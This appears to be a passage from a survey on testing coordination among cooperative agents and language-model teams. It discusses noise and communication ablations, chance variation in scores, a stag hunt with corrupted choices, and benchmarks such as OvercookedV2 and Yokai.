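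Agents may also keep a steady score under noise because they make little use of what they observe. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, added random errors to the observations of agents in two simple navigation tasks. The agents whose actions depended more on their current observations lost more of their score. A tester can replace every message with a random one, and if the score doesn't change, the agents weren't using the messages.

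To test agents with unequal noise, the tester needs four pairings: both accurate, both noisy, and the two mixed cases. If a mixed pair does no better than two noisy agents, it is wasting the accurate agent's information, as did the agents that Anwar and colleagues trained under a single noise model.

Two agents can succeed together while giving the same signals opposite meanings, as pairs did in the experiment by Kondylidis and colleagues. Pairing each agent with a newcomer exposes the mismatch. The tester should score the newcomer separately with each member, and score its first rounds separately from later ones. The first rounds show whether the newcomer already shares the team's convention, and the later rounds show whether it can learn it.

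### Comparing with a fully informed team

If a team fails even when every member has all the information, better communication won't help. If it succeeds only with full information, the problem lies somewhere between one agent's observation and another's action. Chu and Shen used this comparison to show that probability reports lost information the agents had.

Language models, however, don't always do best with full information. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model that had to choose its next step based on a limited view of a task. The model worked alone, with everything a better-informed agent knew, or with a short message from that agent. The table shows how often it chose both the right kind of action and the right thing to act on.

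| Benchmark | Alone | With the full context | With a message from a larger model | With a message from a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63% | 29% | 78% | 57% |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 89% | 90% | 65% | 92% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 14% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98% | 100% | 75% | 91% |

On ContextBench, the full context halved the model's score, while a short message raised it. A tester who took the full-context score as the upper limit would have concluded that messages could not improve the score. A safer test includes a third comparison, in which the tester writes out the few facts that matter. On BFCL, the model hardly needed help, and messages from either sender made it perform worse. The ToolSandbox and τ-bench figures come from only 72 steps each, so small differences there mean little.

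Xie and colleagues divide the losses into three stages. The sender may leave out something the receiver needs, the receiver may fail to take in what the message contains, or the receiver may take it in and still choose the wrong action. To separate the sender's part from the receiver's, they record a message and replay it word for word to different receivers, so any difference in the results must come from the receivers. In some of these replays, the receiver identified the right thing to act on but took the wrong action, so a better message would not have helped. The reverse test keeps the receiver and changes the sender.

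### How much scores vary by chance

All these comparisons depend on score differences, which can be large by chance in language-model teams. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared ways for agents to warn one another about failed attempts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 customer-service tasks. On the first attempt at each task, there were no earlier failures to share, so all the methods should have scored about the same. Yet one beat another by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the same method scored 3 points lower than the other.

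For seven of the ten recent designs reviewed, the reported gains were too small to distinguish from chance differences of this size. The gains may still be real, because those designs used other models and tasks, where chance may matter less. A tester should measure chance variation directly by running the same system at least twice on the same tasks.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also recommend separately scoring the tasks in which the coordination method had something to do. This removes irrelevant tasks but can leave very few. In their comparisons, only 8 to 17 tasks remained in which one method succeeded and the other failed, too few to detect a moderate improvement.

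### Reversed choices in a stag hunt

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents chose separately from what they ended up doing, which let them locate the source of a failure. They tested seven language models by having groups of two, three or five copies of the same model play a stag hunt for up to four rounds. In the main setting, five players take part and the hunt succeeds if at least three hunt the stag. Hunting a hare always earns 2 points. Hunting the stag earns 4 if the hunt succeeds and nothing if it fails.

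The agents choose one after another, and each publishes its choice with a one-sentence reason. A program reverses the choices of some agents, which the researchers call corrupted, and has the model write a new reason to fit. The reversed choice appears in the public record and counts in the hunt. The agents don't know about these changes.

An agent doesn't need much confidence in the others to hunt the stag. Suppose each of the other four will hunt it with probability q, independently. The hunt succeeds if at least two of them do, which has probability

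P = 1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³.

The subtracted terms are the probabilities that none of them does and that exactly one does. Hunting the stag earns 4P on average, so it is worthwhile if 4P ≥ 2, or P ≥ ½. This holds when q is at least about 0.39. If the hunt needed all five players, the condition would be q⁴ ≥ ½, so q would have to be at least 0.84.

Liu and colleagues used this cutoff as a rough guide to the agents' behaviour. When they took the share of stag reports so far in the round as an agent's estimate of q, the cutoff predicted its choice correctly 83% of the time. Rules that also used earlier rounds did slightly better, at 85%. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, all the rules were right only about 62% of the time. These matches don't show that the models calculate anything like q.

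The table shows how often the hunt succeeded in the five-player setting, and how often it would have succeeded if the program had not changed the last set of choices.

| | One of five agents corrupted (20%) | Four of five corrupted (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success according to the original choices | 97% | 78% |
| Actual success | 97% | 12% |

Most of the agents still wanted to hunt the stag, although the bottom row alone could suggest that they had stopped trusting one another. When more than 40% of the agents are corrupted, the hunt fails even if all five choose the stag, because the program reverses at least three of those choices and leaves at most two hunters. With four corrupted agents, the group would have succeeded if everyone had chosen the hare, because the program would have turned four of them into stag hunters.

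The players' optimism also lowered their scores. With four corrupted agents, the remaining agent earned 1.44 points per round on average, less than the 2 it could have earned by hunting hares. It would have earned 3.03 if the program had carried out everyone's original choices.

The experiment can't show how agents respond to misleading messages alone, because the program reverses the report and the action together. Suppose agent A chooses the stag and the program changes this to a hare. Agent B reads that A is hunting a hare, which is wrong about A's original choice but right about what A does. This is an implementation error whose result everyone observes correctly, and B may be sensible to become more cautious. The 78% figure can't replace a test without corruption either, since many of those choices came after the agents had read reversed reports. The five-player setting had no runs without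 corruption.

In a follow-up with three of the models, the program replaced the corrupted agents' choices with random ones instead of reversing them. The hunt succeeded in 82% of first rounds, compared with 61% under reversal, but the difference had disappeared by the third round. This version also changed reports and actions together, so it leaves the same question open.

A full design would vary the two separately.

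| | Program carries out the original choices | Program reverses corrupted agents' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports show the original choices | Baseline | Hidden implementation errors |
| Reports show reversed choices | Misleading messages alone | The condition that Liu and colleagues tested |

They name the bottom-left condition as missing from their study. It should use the same models, speaking orders and corrupted positions as the baseline, with between one and four corrupted agents. Any fall in success would then come from changes in the agents' choices, because the program would carry out every choice as made. The agent that speaks first in the first round provides a check. It has read no reports, so it should behave as it does in the baseline. If the players learn the results, later rounds need separate analysis, because a hunt that succeeds after four reports of "hare" shows them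 that some reports were false.

### Whether benchmarks require coordination

A standard benchmark can save a designer the work of building such tests, but only if agents can't do well on it by simpler means. Tessera and colleagues checked this for 37 scenarios from seven collections by training agents with a memory of earlier steps and agents that reacted only to their current observation, with ten runs of each. They counted memory as useful if the agents with memory scored significantly higher and their actions depended on that memory.

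They also tested whether one agent's private history helped to predict another agent's action. For agents i and j, they estimated

I(Hᵢ; Aⱼ | Hⱼ),

the information that agent i's history Hᵢ gives about agent j's action Aⱼ beyond what j's own history Hⱼ already gives. Such estimates can be above zero by chance, so the researchers shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, repeated the calculation, and counted only values higher than the shuffled average.

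| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory was useful | A teammate's history helped to predict actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE (navigation and signalling) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, older maps (combat) | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| SMAX, newer maps (combat) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| MaBrax (robot control) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Memory was useful in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. In the others, a high score is no evidence that agents can infer hidden facts over time. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) had also argued that many common benchmarks don't require this kind of reasoning.

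These results describe what agents learned under two standard training methods, not everything the games could require. Hanabi hides information from its players, but these agents did not benefit significantly from memory. An agent may need memory only when it plays with an unfamiliar partner. If it has always used a fixed code with its training partner, it has no reason to remember how that partner used each signal, but it would need to remember this to learn a new partner's code.

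The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that researchers often evaluate language-model teams on tasks meant for a single agent. More computing power can improve scores on these tasks without any coordination, so it would be useful to compare each team with a single agent that has the same computing budget.

### Overcooked and its replacement

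For years, researchers used the cooking game Overcooked to test whether agents could work with strangers. Gessler and colleagues suspected that many failures had little to do with conventions. If a stranger left plates on an unusual counter, for example, the agent would stand in a corner because it had never seen a kitchen in that state.

To test this, the researchers trained ten agents by self-play and regularly saved situations that arose when the agents played with one another. Each agent then started its training episodes from these situations but still practised only with its own partner, so the agents could not develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores for the three layouts in which agents that had not trained together had trouble playing together.

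| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own partner / stranger | With saved situations: own partner / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

The extra situations roughly doubled the score with unfamiliar partners in two layouts and nearly closed the gap in the third. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their results support this conclusion best for Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, a 71-point gap remained, so unfamiliar situations may not be the only cause there.

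Their replacement, OvercookedV2, gives agents information they have to share. Each agent sees only the squares near it. The game picks a recipe at random and shows it at one place in the kitchen, which some agents can't see. Agents can signal by leaving ingredients on counters or by the way they move, but a stranger may not understand these signals.

The new layouts test three abilities. In the "grounded" layouts, an agent can give up some points to press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, much as Alice can remove the wall in the cat-and-dog game. The "test-time" layouts have no such button, but the agents learn whether each delivery was correct and can use this to work out a code together. In the "demo" layouts, an agent has to infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot.

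The researchers compared ordinary self-play, self-play with saved situations, other-play, and a method called fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier, less skilled versions. The table shows average scores in the simpler layout of each kind, first with the agent's own partner and then with a stranger. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative.

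| Layout | Self-play | With saved situations | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Test-time | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Demo | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |

Every method scored far lower with unfamiliar partners than with its self-play peers, except fictitious co-play, which did poorly with both. In the more complex layouts, no method averaged more than 62 with unfamiliar partners. Saved situations helped much more in the demo layout than in the other two, so unfamiliar situations probably still account for part of the difficulty in that layout. The audit by Tessera and colleagues gives some independent support for the new design. A teammate's private history helped predict actions in 9 of the 11 OvercookedV2 scenarios, compared with one of five in the original game.

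### Yokai

Hanabi has become less useful for testing coordination with new partners, because the best agents now score almost as well with them as with their training partners. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns Yōkai, another cooperative card game, into a benchmark.

In the smallest version of Yokai, nine face-down cards in three colours lie on a grid, and the players must group them by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then either reveals a hint card or places one already face up. A hint can show several colours, and a player may place it on a card whose colour it doesn't show. In Hanabi, by contrast, hints are always true and the cards stay in their owner's hand.

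A player can also end the game early, which is how teams can earn the most points. If the cards are grouped correctly, the team gets 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one revealed but not placed, and 1 for each one correctly placed, and loses 1 for each wrong hint. A two-player game has four hint cards, so a team that wins after placing all of them correctly gets 4 points, and the theoretical maximum is 20. If a player ends the game too soon, the team gets nothing or loses points.

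| Training method | Score: own partner / stranger | Share of early endings that won: own partner / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 / 1.6 | 92% / 50% |
| Self-play with a large bonus for randomness | 7.5 / 4.1 | 99% / 69% |
| Other-play | 6.6 / 4.8 | 93% / 83% |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 4.5 / 2.8 | 89% / 78% |

The right-hand column shows how misread signals cause mistakes. When paired with a stranger, self-play agents ended games less often than usual, but half of the games they ended were losses. They acted on beliefs about the cards that their partner's moves no longer supported. Even the best score with strangers, 4.8, is only slightly above the 4 points available for a cautious win.

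Of the three methods designed for play with strangers, other-play does best in Yokai but worst in Hanabi, where the randomness bonus does best. A designer who chose a method by its Hanabi score could therefore choose badly for another task. Other-play also depends on which symmetries the designer includes. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues shuffled only the colours and left out rotations of the grid, its score with strangers fell from 4.8 to 2.1.

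Five people who played 25 games averaged 5.7 and never ended a game too soon. They had to remember the cards, whereas the agents in the table could always see the colour of any card they had looked at before. Without this help, agents scored close to zero, even with their own partners. Larger teams and the full set of 16 cards were also too hard for the agents.

### What these tests leave out

Most of these tests are short, and some failures take time to appear. At a 1% error rate, for example, two tit-for-tat players still cooperate about 96% of the time in the fourth round, so a four-round test like Liu and colleagues' would hardly detect their gradual shift to feuding. The tester should run the agents long enough to see whether errors accumulate, or raise the error rate until they do.

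Mixed teams are also rare in tests of language models. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tests teams of 2 to 100 agents, but every agent in a team uses the same model. Liu and colleagues tried mixing models and found no significant difference, though they had too few matched runs to draw a general conclusion. A cross-play table with one row and one column per model would be an easy first step.

Open-ended language is harder to test than a choice between two words, because a message can be partly right. A tester could record a message, change one detail, such as the name of a town, and replay it to see whether the receiver notices or asks. The wording of the task also needs testing. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others, while another had a big red arrow pointing to it. Programs written by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff,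 but Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. The two models might have coordinated if the labels had been different.

Human partners are the most expensive to include in these tests. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers simulated human players for Hanabi, trained on more than 100,000 human games, and about 3,000 recorded games that other researchers can use. Researchers can repeat a test thousands of times with the simulated players. But these players imitate how people played with other people, so they may not show how someone would adapt to an unfamiliar agent or when that person would stop trusting its signals.
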